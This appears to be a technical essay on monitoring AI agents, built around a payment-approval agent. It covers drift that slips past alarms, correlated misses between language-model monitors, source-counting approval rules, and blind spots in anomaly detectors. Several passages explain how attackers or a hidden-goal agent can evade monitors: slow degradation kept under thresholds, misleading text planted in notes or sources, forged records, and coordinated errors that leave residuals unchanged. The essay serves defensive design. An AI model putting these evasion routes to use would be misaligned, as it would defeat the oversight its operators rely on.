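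A monitor that averages results across agents can hide a failing agent in the same way, but it takes many small gains to offset a large failure. Suppose nine agents improve by 5 points each and a tenth falls by 95. If all ten have the same weight, the total falls by 50 points and the average by 5. It would take 19 improving agents to offset the failure. With ten agents, the average rises only if the failing agent has less than 5% of the weight, perhaps because it handles few requests.

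Even a partial offset can hide the failure, because a fall of 5 points would not trigger many alarms. The payment monitor's threshold, for instance, is 20 points below its healthy score. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives an example in which one agent's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and the rate for the whole group rises from 0.10% to 0.15%, far below a typical alert threshold of 5%. These figures imply that the agent handles about 5% of the requests, so it could fail on 98% of its own requests without pushing the group's rate to the threshold.

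Nguyen and colleagues describe this case as a possible threat, not an actual incident. They used generative AI to propose about 1,700 candidate threats and had a specialist review the list, so the example shows how an aggregate can mislead but not how often this happens.

### When the baseline moves with the drift

Many monitors compare each new reading with a recent one and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. Suppose a monitor compares each week's reading with the previous week's and allows a fall of up to 0.05. An input that starts at 0.95 and loses 0.01 a week will fall to 0.65 after 30 weeks without triggering the alarm.

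A longer comparison period catches the drift only if it is long enough. The average of the previous eight weeks lags the current reading by 4.5 weeks, so the difference is 0.045 and the alarm still does not sound. With ten weeks, the difference is 0.055 and the alarm sounds. In general, the alarm does not sound for any decline whose weekly rate multiplied by the lag stays below the threshold. An attacker who knows the rule can deliberately keep the decline slow enough to avoid the alarm, and Nguyen and colleagues list slow degradation that resembles normal variation as a threat.

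Keeping the original baseline solves this problem, and a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method from industrial quality control, makes the comparison more sensitive. Each week the monitor takes the shortfall below the fixed baseline, subtracts an allowance for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the monitor resets it to zero. With an allowance of 0.025 and an alarm at 0.25, the steady loss of 0.01 a week triggers the alarm in week 10, when the input has lost 0.10. If the readings have a standard deviation of 0.05, a healthy input would cause a false alarm roughly once in 900 weeks.

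Operators still have good reasons to refresh a baseline. If the company's suppliers change or it approves a new version of the agent, a monitor that compares everything with the first month could sound its alarm permanently. But an automatic refresh makes any change since the last one part of the baseline, so a sensible compromise is to refresh only after someone has checked the new state, and to keep the original baseline for comparison.

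### When the reading stops meaning the same thing

Drift can also occur in the relation between a reading and the true state. Guan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in the data a model works with. In a covariate shift, the cases change, but the right answer for each case stays the same. In a label shift, the outcomes become more or less common. In a concept shift, the right answer for the same case changes, for example because doctors have adopted new diagnostic guidelines.

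A concept shift is especially hard for a monitor to detect because the readings may not change. In the payment example, 95% of payments match an invoice, and almost every matching invoice is genuine. If fraudsters insert their own invoices into the company's records, the match rate can stay at 95% while the share of genuine payments falls. The input still measures whether payments match invoices, but a match is now weaker evidence that a payment is sound.

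Guan and colleagues describe a related case from a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients correctly by risk, but their stated probabilities drifted away from the actual frequencies. A monitor that checked only the ranking would have missed this drift. Accurate probabilities matter wherever an action depends on a fixed threshold. If runs that score 0.80 used to fail 1% of the time and now fail 5%, an alarm threshold of 0.75 permits much more risk than its designers intended, even if lower scores still indicate worse runs.

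### The population stability index

Banks and other users of predictive models often look for drift with the population stability index, or PSI. It compares how a quantity is distributed now with how it was distributed in a reference period. The analyst divides the quantity into ranges and calculates

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is the share of cases in range *i* during the reference period and *a*ᵢ is the share now. The index is 0 if nothing has changed and grows as the two distributions move apart. A common industry rule treats a value above 0.2 as drift.

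The table applies the index to the sizes of the payments that the agent makes.

| | Reference month | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small payments | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Medium payments | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Large payments | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| PSI against the reference month | – | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| PSI against the previous month | – | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The index crosses 0.2 in the second month when measured against the fixed reference, but stays at 0.06 when measured against the previous month. Refreshing the baseline is especially likely to hide gradual drift because the index grows roughly with the square of a small change. If a shift happens in ten equal steps, the index for each step is about a hundredth of the index for the whole shift.

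The index also has limitations that a fixed reference does not remove. It counts gains and losses alike, so it does not distinguish improvement from deterioration. Movement within a range does not change it. When analysts calculate it for one quantity at a time, it misses changes in how quantities combine, such as large payments going to new suppliers instead of old ones. Rare events barely affect it. If dangerous requests rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the index is only about 0.02. Most importantly, a pure concept shift leaves it at 0, because it uses no information about whether the decisions were right.

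### Eleven years of loans

In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested a composite drift monitor on 1,370,742 loans that the American lender Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. Lenders may wait one to three years to learn whether a borrower defaults, so the monitor had to work without outcomes. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans, left it unchanged, and compared each later year with 2008.

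The monitor has four weighted alarms. Two apply the PSI, one to the borrowers' characteristics (weight 1/3) and one to the model's scores (1/6). The other two measure how uncertain the predictions are (1/4) and how far the model's confidence has moved from its original distribution (1/4). The composite adds up the weights of the alarms that are on, so here 1 means the greatest concern.

| Year | PSI, borrowers' characteristics | PSI, model's scores | Composite |
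|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.583 |
| 2010 | 1.001 | 0.052 | 0.583 |
| 2011 | 1.402 | 0.243 | 0.833 |
| 2012 | 1.647 | 0.489 | 1.000 |
| 2018 | 1.958 | 0.759 | 1.000 |

The first row shows why the choice of input matters. By 2009, the index for the borrowers' characteristics was already at twice the study's threshold of 0.25, while the model's scores had hardly moved. The composite also doesn't show how far each input has drifted. Between 2009 and 2010, the index for the borrowers' characteristics doubled, but the composite stayed the same because the alarm for that index was already on. From 2012, all four alarms were on, so the composite could not rise further.

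Solozobov then added artificial drift to the data. Random noise in three borrower characteristics changed the composite in only one of the ten years, 2011, when it triggered the fourth alarm a year early. The separate measurements were more informative, but they moved in different directions. In 2013, the noise raised both PSI values, while the measures of uncertainty and confidence moved slightly back towards normal.

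In another version, Solozobov left the borrowers' characteristics alone and reversed the recorded outcomes of some loans, from 3% of them in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onwards. More than 300,000 outcomes were reversed in the last six years, but none of the four measurements changed, because the monitor never uses the outcomes. Solozobov therefore presents the result as a check on a known limit, not as a discovery. The practical advice is to audit a sample of decisions whenever the true outcomes become available.

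The study is a stress test, since few lenders would use a model for ten years without retraining it. Solozobov could also compare the data with and without the artificial drift, whereas an operator sees only one version and cannot as easily tell harmful drift from ordinary change. The uncertainty alarm may also reveal little about drift. It sounds above 0.5, but a model that gave every borrower the 2009 default rate of 13% would already have an uncertainty of about 0.56, so the alarm could have been on from the start.

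### A permanent fault that hides new errors

An input that is always in alarm can hide a new problem just as well as one that always looks healthy. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) observed this in an early-stage AI system for financial audits. They created 120 synthetic bundles of invoices, bank statements and other documents. Twenty were clean, and the other 100 each contained one deliberate error, such as a wrong total or an impossible sequence of dates. Each bundle with an error also had a clean counterpart, for a total of 220 runs.

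The system had two known faults. It read every document as an invoice, and the component that was supposed to compare documents received nothing to compare. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and 10,057 of them came from a single check that flagged the misread documents. This check produced about 46 findings per run whether or not the bundle contained an error. Boston and colleagues had expected errors to increase the variation between findings, but the runs with errors were indistinguishable from the clean ones.

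The deliberate errors apparently added no findings, because a system that misreads every document in the same way produces the same findings for a correct invoice and a false one. Dilution does not explain this result. The number of findings from the dominant check had a standard deviation of only about 1 per run, so a comparison of 100 pairs would easily have revealed even one extra finding per error.

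Boston and colleagues limit their claim to faults that affect every document equally. If a fault occurred only in long documents, errors in short ones should still be visible. They tested one system on one audit procedure and used no language models as graders, so the result may not hold for other designs. The experiment compares runs with and without errors instead of following a system over time, so it provides direct evidence about masking but only indirect evidence about drift.

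Boston and colleagues' method of sorting findings by severity sent only 243 of them to human reviewers, but 220 of these came from a check that misfired in every run because the test software counted hidden system files as documents. They recommend repairing such permanent faults first, and predict that the 46 findings per run would then drop to nearly zero and errors in individual documents would become detectable. They have not yet tested this on a repaired system.

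## When is an additional check independent?

A common defence against a failure that one check misses is to add another. Two checks are independent if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. If each check misses 5% of failures and the two are independent, they both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, and *p* is the share of failures that each one misses, the share that both miss is

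*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation between misses | Both checks miss | Second check misses when the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second check still catches two thirds of the failures that the first misses, so it is worth having. But a designer who assumes the checks are independent will underestimate the remaining risk almost sevenfold.

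Misses often correlate because the checks share a cause of error, such as a data source or a base model. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose a shared flaw makes every check miss the same 1.55% or so of failures, and the checks are otherwise independent. If two checks each miss 5% of failures overall, their misses then have a correlation of 0.3. Adding a third such check lowers the joint miss rate only from 1.7% to 1.6%, and further checks with the same flaw cannot bring it below 1.55%. If three checks with 5% miss rates were fully independent, all three would miss only one failure in 8,000.

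In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) multiplies miss rates to defend the use of imperfect AI assistants in laboratories. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an assistant notices 70%, together they miss 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% if their errors are independent. Radpour expects the errors to be largely uncorrelated because a language model does not get tired or lose concentration. With a correlation of 0.3, however, they would miss about 11.5%. Radpour regards uncritical deference to the assistant as the most dangerous case. A researcher who acts only on hazards the assistant reports would miss 30%, compared with 20% when working alone.

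### Twenty-seven separately written programs

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

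*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

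The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. Even if every version had failed independently on 1% of the tests, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight failing together at least once in a million tests would have been about 1 in 5,000. Ganssle quotes the conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

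Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes on the harder parts of a problem. When they asked the programmers which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later suggested that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause such joint failures. This is a reason to doubt that a different prompt or programming language makes a second check in an AI monitor independent.

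*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to criticism from some proponents of N-version programming. The experiment covered one problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. It tested whether versions fail independently, not whether voting helps, and a majority vote of three versions may still be more reliable than one version. The experiment's conclusion is that designers must include dependent errors when they calculate reliability.

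Dependence between checks is hard to measure when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability life-critical systems need. AI monitors have much higher miss rates, so testing for independence is more practical. In a test with 1,000 known failures, two checks that each miss 5% would both miss two or three on average if they were independent, and about 17 if their correlation were 0.3. With only 50 known failures, the expected numbers of shared misses are 0.1 and 0.8, which are too close to distinguish reliably.

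### Three units and one voting rule on Qantas Flight 72

Even if several sensors fail independently, the rule that combines their data can be a single point of failure. The Airbus A330 operating as Qantas Flight 72 on 7 October 2008 had three units that supplied air data to the flight computers, whereas the automatic system on the 737 MAX used one sensor at a time. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, one of the three units began to send intermittent false values while the aircraft was cruising. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to false spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down. The upset injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

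The other two units did not share the fault, but the algorithm the flight computers used to process the three angle-of-attack values had a weakness. It normally rejected a false spike from one unit, but it could accept the false value if another spike came 1.2 seconds after the first. Adding more units of the same kind would not necessarily have helped if the algorithm had handled their data the same way.

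AI monitors can have the same weakness. If five well-separated checks send their verdicts to one program that decides whether a payment goes out, that program needs its own tests, including cases where one check intermittently sends false values.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many recent monitors use one language model to check another, and designers often choose a model from a different company in the hope that its errors will differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how much models' errors differ. The study used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, in 1,800 pairs.

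For the multiple-choice questions, they counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed on their errors more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. The study's regression for HELM implies that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average, give the same answer on about 74% of the questions that both get wrong. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them.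 A different company name is therefore weak evidence of independence.

The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it can't be used as the correlation in the formula for joint misses. A payment monitor has only two verdicts, so two monitors that are both wrong about a payment always agree. The relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same payment. The random baseline also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, which is rarely true.

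The résumé task comes closer to what a monitor designer needs. Kim and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ratings and found that, for two typical models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, which shift both models' deviations in the same direction.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what happens when a judge resembles the model it grades. Their measure of similarity is

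κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. This correction matters because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. For two yes-or-no checks with equal error rates, κ equals the correlation between their errors, so in this form it can go straight into the formula for joint misses. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer.

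Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. The score a judge gave a model correlated with the model's similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because a more accurate model deserves a higher score and also tends to resemble a capable judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right on 71% of the questions and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen model was right on 41% and Llama on 51%.

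Kim and colleagues found the same tendency when they used one model's answers as the answer key for judging other models. The judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A payment monitor can make this error if its judge finds an agent's flawed reasoning convincing because it would have reasoned the same way.

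Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The studies tested models available by early 2025 on questions and résumés, not on records of agents' actions, and nobody was trying to deceive the models. The results therefore don't show how often monitors fail together under attack.

### Twelve monitors that read three sources

In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) studied this question using an agent that pays invoices. Each monitor saw the user's request, the proposed payment, the agent's note justifying it, and one of three sources: the invoice email, the company's own vendor record, or the supplier's web portal. Zanolini paired each source with each of four small language models, one each from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and Google, to make twelve monitors.

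A monitor can fail by approving a fraudulent payment or by blocking a correct one. In some attacks, Zanolini placed false details or misleading text in one source, which only four of the twelve monitors read. In others, Zanolini placed misleading text in the agent's note, which all twelve read. For each attack, Zanolini recorded which monitors gave the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments. An approval rule must stop fraud whichever set of monitors an attack fools, while still letting correct payments through.

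Zanolini fixed the hypotheses and success criteria before running any model on the payments, both in a pilot with 2,200 test cases and in a confirmation study with 6,560 new ones. The pilot listed all the sets of monitors that were fooled, without separating those that blocked correct payments from those that approved fraudulent ones. Two of the listed sets together contained all twelve monitors. If the same sets could fail in either direction, no approval rule could be reliable. An attacker could make one set block a correct payment, leaving only members of the other to approve it, and those same members could also be fooled into approving a fraudulent payment. Under the criteria fixed in advance, this result stopped a planned larger study.

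However, the two kinds of failure had different patterns. The largest sets of monitors that approved fraud were the three groups of four that read the same source. The sets that blocked correct payments had eight to ten monitors, from several model families and all three sources. The two sets that together covered all twelve monitors both blocked correct payments. Misleading notes could lead monitors to block a payment but almost never to approve a fraud.

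The pattern suggests approving a payment if the approving monitors have, between them, read at least two different sources. Counting votes works less well. A forged source can lead to four approvals, so a safe threshold needs at least five votes. But a misleading note can leave only two to four monitors approving a correct payment, which a five-vote threshold would block. In the pilot, those approvals always came from at least two sources, so requiring two sources would let the payment through.

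The confirmation study compared the rules on attacks that Zanolini had not used to tune them.

| Approval rule | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.9% |
| Best vote count, with votes weighted by each monitor's accuracy | 7.4% |
| Best fixed number of equal votes | 33.2% |
| Majority | 57.1% |

The weighted vote and the rule that counts sources each approved 0.1% of frauds, so the advantage in the first two rows did not come from approving more frauds. The difference of 6.5 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 9.8. Most of the correct payments in this test were under attack, so these rates do not predict how many payments a company would hold up on an ordinary day.

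The experiment's design explains part of the result about fraud, because false details in one source can reach only the monitors that read it. The experiment also found that the shared note did not spread the failure further. On the payments used to develop the misleading notes, no note made its target approve more than 8.3% of frauds. The shared note was, however, the common cause of the failures in which monitors blocked correct payments. When Zanolini hid it from the monitors in a separate test, no attack made any of them block half of the correct payments.

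Pairs of monitors that read the same source tended to fail together under attack, with a rank correlation of 0.70. For pairs from the same model family, the correlation was 0.01. Shared errors on ordinary payments also did not predict which pairs would fail together under attack. A low correlation in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence that two monitors will remain independent when someone tries to deceive them. These results do not contradict Kim and colleagues, whose models all saw the same question and faced no attacker.

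### Where counting sources broke down

The rule works only if monitors on at least two sources still approve during every blocking attack. Zanolini predicted that the confirmation study would meet this condition, but it did not. One misleading note made ten of the twelve monitors block correct payments. The other two still approved, but both read the invoice email, and a forged invoice could make the same two approve a fraud. The approvals would be identical in both cases, so no rule based on the twelve monitors could tell them apart. Zanolini had decided in advance how to interpret this outcome and reports it as a negative result.

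Adding a thirteenth monitor restored the condition. This monitor was a rule engine, ordinary software that compares the payment's fields with the company's vendor record. Misleading text cannot change its result, although a forged record can. During the attack that had defeated the other monitors, the approvals came from the rule engine and the two invoice readers, which count as one source, so there were two sources in total. With the rule engine included, counting sources blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote count. Zanolini had also planned this test in advance.

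Results also differed with more capable models, though this part of the study was not pre-registered. Zanolini tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2, mostly with attacks developed against the small models. In all four, fraud succeeded only through a source that the monitor read. Misleading notes made DeepSeek block 45% of the correct payments they targeted, but none made the other three block any. Argon blocked one payment because of text planted in a source. When monitors ignore such text, a two-out-of-three vote works as well as counting sources, so the advantage of counting sources depends on some monitors being vulnerable to text that makes them block payments.

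The closed models also differed from one another. When a source contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering, Opus refused 30% of correct payments, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none. The line affects only the readers of that source, so the readers of the other two sources can still approve the payment.

Payment approval is a favourable case because independent records exist and software can compare the fields. Zanolini used one synthetic task and expects the results to apply less clearly to judgements on which competent monitors may disagree. Persuasion may also work better in other settings. Zanolini cites work by Redwood Research in which persuasive text led monitors of coding agents to let harmful actions pass, and such a failure could spread from monitors that read one source to monitors that read another. An attacker who corrupts two sources can defeat the rule,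 and two records that draw on the same upstream feed count as one source.

### A criterion for adding a monitor

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a general test of whether another monitor can add anything. It describes each monitor by the situations that monitor cannot distinguish. For example, a thermometer marked only in whole degrees cannot distinguish 20.1° from 20.3°. Several monitors together can distinguish two situations if at least one of them can, so an added monitor helps only if it distinguishes two situations that no existing monitor can.

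In the payment example, the agent either actually pays suppliers in order of due date or claims to do so while a hidden email determines whom it pays first. All five existing readings are 0.95 in both cases. The table applies the criterion to five possible additional checks.

| Added check | Honest agent | Agent steered by the email | Separates the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second language model reads the stated reasoning | Plausible | Plausible | No |
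| A check against the vendor record | Match | Match | No |
| A check against the supplier's portal | Match | Match | No |
| Software compares the payment order with the due dates | Same order | Different order | Yes, unless the two orders happen to coincide |
| A rerun shows the agent only invoices and purchase orders | Same order | Different order | Yes, if the email changes the order |

The second language model fails the test however capable it is, because the agent can write the same text in both situations. The two record checks fail because every payment goes to a genuine supplier for a genuine invoice. Zanolini's rule would therefore approve these payments, and the study excludes well-formed actions that should not take place. Comparing the payment order with the due dates requires only simple software, but it is the more useful addition because it checks something the existing monitors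 do not.

Mahran also considers a model that controls one of the channels through which a monitor observes it. If the monitor compares all the channels and the model cannot influence the others, the model can hide only differences that no other channel shows. A log that the agent cannot alter adds an independent channel, but a written explanation from the agent does not if the agent already controls its stated reasoning.

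The criterion is a yes-or-no test that ignores random error, so it counts a second grader that draws the same distinctions as adding nothing, even though averaging the two grades would be less noisy. It also shows only whether the information is available, not whether the monitor uses it correctly. The voting algorithm on Flight 72 had data from two sound units and still accepted the false spike. Finally, nobody has a list of the situations that a given language model confuses, so designers have to approximate the test with pairs of cases that differ only in the failure they want to catch.

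### Shared errors in the margin of error

Correlation also affects how certain a composite score appears. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* calculates this effect for a chain of two agents with a combined score of about 0.83. The study scored both agents on the same 300 test cases, so an unusually easy or hard sample shifts both scores in the same direction, and their errors have a correlation of 0.71.

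| Treatment of the errors | 95% confidence interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Measured correlation of 0.71 | 0.787 to 0.867 | 0.080 |
| Assumed independence | 0.796 to 0.857 | 0.061 |

Assuming independence understates the interval's width by 23.6%. When two scores contribute equally to the uncertainty, the true interval is √(1 + ρ) times as wide as the one that assumes independence, here √1.71, or about 1.31 times. If a rule required the whole interval to lie above 0.79, the chain would pass under the assumption of independence but fail with the measured correlation.

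The study also simulated an agent with one check before it acts and another afterwards. Neither check received the other's verdict, but their evidence overlapped. Their scores had a correlation of 0.31, and assuming independence understated the interval's width by 11.0%. When errors correlate negatively, the assumption makes the interval too wide. In the paper's analysis of German credit data, assuming independence changed the width by between −1% and +3%, depending on the model and the formula.

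These figures measure uncertainty about a score, not how often two checks miss the same failure. A wider interval may lead an operator to collect more test cases, but it doesn't help the checks detect failures they both miss.

### What independence costs

Independent checks cost money. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the cost of N independent versions of a program at around N times the cost of one, and notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to create. But ten versions from one language model may repeat the same mistake. It is harder to avoid paying for a separate source of evidence, such as access to a supplier's portal or an employee's time to phone the supplier.

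Another source also takes time to respond. Suppose each of three sources answers within a minute 90% of the time, independently of the others. A rule that needs all three can decide within a minute only 73% of the time. A rule that needs any two can do so 97% of the time, compared with 90% for a rule that waits for one particular source. Zanolini's design works this way. It releases a payment as soon as monitors on two sources have approved it, and refuses the payment if they have not done so by a deadline.

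The largest drawback of additional checks may be that they block correct actions. If two checks each wrongly block 5% of correct payments and both must approve, independent checks block 9.75% of them. If the wrongful blocks have a correlation of 0.3, the checks block 8.3%, because more of the errors fall on the same payments. Independence therefore reduces missed failures but increases false alarms when any single check can block an action.

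Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a month, of which ten are faulty. With one check that misses 5% of faulty payments and wrongly blocks 5% of correct ones, a faulty payment gets through every two months on average. Adding a second, independent check with the same error rates and the power to block payments on its own reduces that to one every 40 months, but it also blocks about 475 more correct payments each month. That is about 1,000 correct payments blocked for each additional faulty payment stopped. If each wrongly blocked payment costs $5 in staff time, the second check saves money only if a faulty payment costs the company more than about $5,000.

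Requiring only two approvals out of three avoids many of these holds. In an illustration by Zanolini, an attacker makes the invoice and the portal look tampered with, and the readers checking them each refuse 30% of correct payments, as Opus did. If the third check, a rule engine on the vendor record, approves and the two readers' refusals are independent, 91% of correct payments still go through, compared with 49% if all three must approve.

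The more permissive rule also lets a fraud through after fewer errors. One forged source and one mistaken approval from another source are enough, and this happened in 0.1% of the fraud cases in the confirmation study. Zanolini tested a stricter rule that requires two approvals from outside any one source. It removed these errors but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

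## What does anomaly detection add, and what can it not see?

An anomaly detector raises an alarm when readings depart from their normal pattern or from one another. It needs no example of the failure, which is useful because nobody can list in advance every way an AI agent may go wrong. It can also catch an odd combination of readings that look normal individually. Suppose two inputs each average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and usually move together, with a correlation of 0.9. If one reads 0.95 and the other 0.85, each is only one standard deviation from its average, but the gap between them is about 4.5 times the gap's standard deviation.

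Many detectors use residuals, the differences between each reading and the value predicted from the other readings. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement in industrial control, in which the detector reduces the residuals to one number and raises an alarm when that number exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold causes more false alarms, while a higher one lets an attacker do more damage before the alarm sounds.

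### Three ways to connect a detector to a composite score

A designer can add the detector's result to the score as one more input, give the detector a veto that stops the agent regardless of the score, or use the detector to reject suspect readings before the monitor combines them. The table applies each option to the payment monitor, which averages its inputs and stops payments when the average is below 0.75. The first four inputs read 0.95. As a sixth input, the detector contributes 1 normally and 0 when it raises an alarm.

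| Fifth input reads | Detector | Detector as sixth input | Detector as veto | Detector rejects the fifth reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | silent | 0.96, payments continue | 0.95, payments continue | 0.95, payments continue |
| 0.95 | alarm | 0.79, payments continue | payments stop | 0.95, payments continue |
| 0.20 | silent | 0.83, payments continue | 0.80, payments continue | 0.80, payments continue |
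| 0.20 | alarm | 0.67, payments stop | payments stop | 0.95, payments continue |

If the detector is added as a sixth input, five healthy readings outweigh its alarm, just as they would outweigh a failure in any other input. If the fifth input has failed and the detector raises no alarm, including the detector raises the score from 0.80 to 0.83.

A veto avoids this, but every false alarm stops the agent. It also gives an adversary another way to cause denial of governance, because they can halt the agent just by making the readings look strange.

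Rejecting suspect readings keeps errors out of the score, but it can also hide a real failure. In the last row of the table, a correct reading of 0.20 among four readings of 0.95 looks like an error, and if the monitor discards it, the score rises to 0.95. A rejected reading should trigger its own response, such as a pause until someone has examined the input. If two readings of the same quantity disagree, at least one is wrong, but the monitor needs a third to suggest which.

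An anomaly detector has to check separate readings before the system merges them. *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested seven perception systems that combine camera images with laser scans. It found that such systems usually couple the sensors so tightly that an error from one can make the whole system fail. Small errors in the sensors' timing or alignment could also cause failures. Timing matters for the detector too, because two accurate readings from different moments can disagree when nothing is wrong.

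### A reading that nothing else predicts

Three readings are enough to show the basic limit of residuals. Suppose the payment monitor measures the match with records twice, once against invoices and once against bank statements, and measures the consistency of the agent's stated reasoning once. If *x* and *y* are the true states of these two inputs and the *e* terms are errors, the readings are

*r*₁ = *x* + *e*₁, *r*₂ = *x* + *e*₂, *r*₃ = *y* + *e*₃

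If the readings are equally precise, the best estimate of *x* is the average of *r*₁ and *r*₂. Their residuals are (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/2 and (*r*₂ − *r*₁)/2, so an error in either one creates a residual. The only estimate of *y* is *r*₃ itself, so its residual is *r*₃ − *r*₃ = 0 whatever its error.

If each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, an alarm that triggers when the first two readings differ by more than 0.14 has a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

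| Error in the readings | Expected difference between the first two | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| First reading 0.30 too high | 0.30 | 99% |
| First and second readings both 0.30 too high | 0 | 5% |
| Third reading 0.75 too high | 0 | 5% |

In the last two rows, the alarm sounds no more often than it would by chance. Making these errors larger would not change that.

A detector could also compare the third reading with its own history. This helps mainly against false-low readings, because a false-high reading of 0.95 matches the history of a healthy agent. If the true value has fallen to 0.20, it is the correct reading that would set off the alarm. A detector that looks for departures from normal is therefore poorly suited to catching the error that matters most in a safety monitor, a failed input that reads as healthy.

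Anomaly detection can catch a false-high reading when the monitor is repeating an old value. Guan and colleagues list missing values and default placeholders among the data anomalies that can make a medical AI system fail suddenly, and a repeated value is a similar fault. Suppose a reading normally varies around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the monitor records it to two decimal places. Five independent readings would all be identical only about once in 55,000 times, so a check for too little variation would soon flag a frozen value that a check for unusual values would miss.

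### Coordinated errors in power grids

Power engineers have studied these blind spots in detail. A grid's control centre estimates the state of the grid from meter readings. In the simplified linear model, the readings are *z* = *Hx* + *e*, where *x* is that state, *e* is the measurement error, and the matrix *H* describes how the state determines the readings. The centre calculates an estimate *x̂* and, to detect bad readings, raises an alarm if the residual *z* − *Hx̂* is too large.

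*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) proves that this test can miss coordinated errors of any size. If the false changes to the readings equal *Hc* for some vector *c*, the estimated state shifts by *c*, and the predicted readings shift by *Hc*. The actual and predicted readings shift by the same amount, so the residual is unchanged. For the three payment readings, *Hc* is (*c*₁, *c*₁, *c*₂), so the test misses equal errors in the first two readings and any error in the third. These are the two cases that the alarm missed in the table.

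The same mathematics gives *m* − *n* independent checks for *m* readings of *n* quantities, so the three payment readings provide only one. Liu and colleagues prove that someone who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always alter their readings without changing the residual. An AI monitor that reads ten unrelated inputs once each has no checks of this kind, and adding an eleventh unrelated input would not create one.

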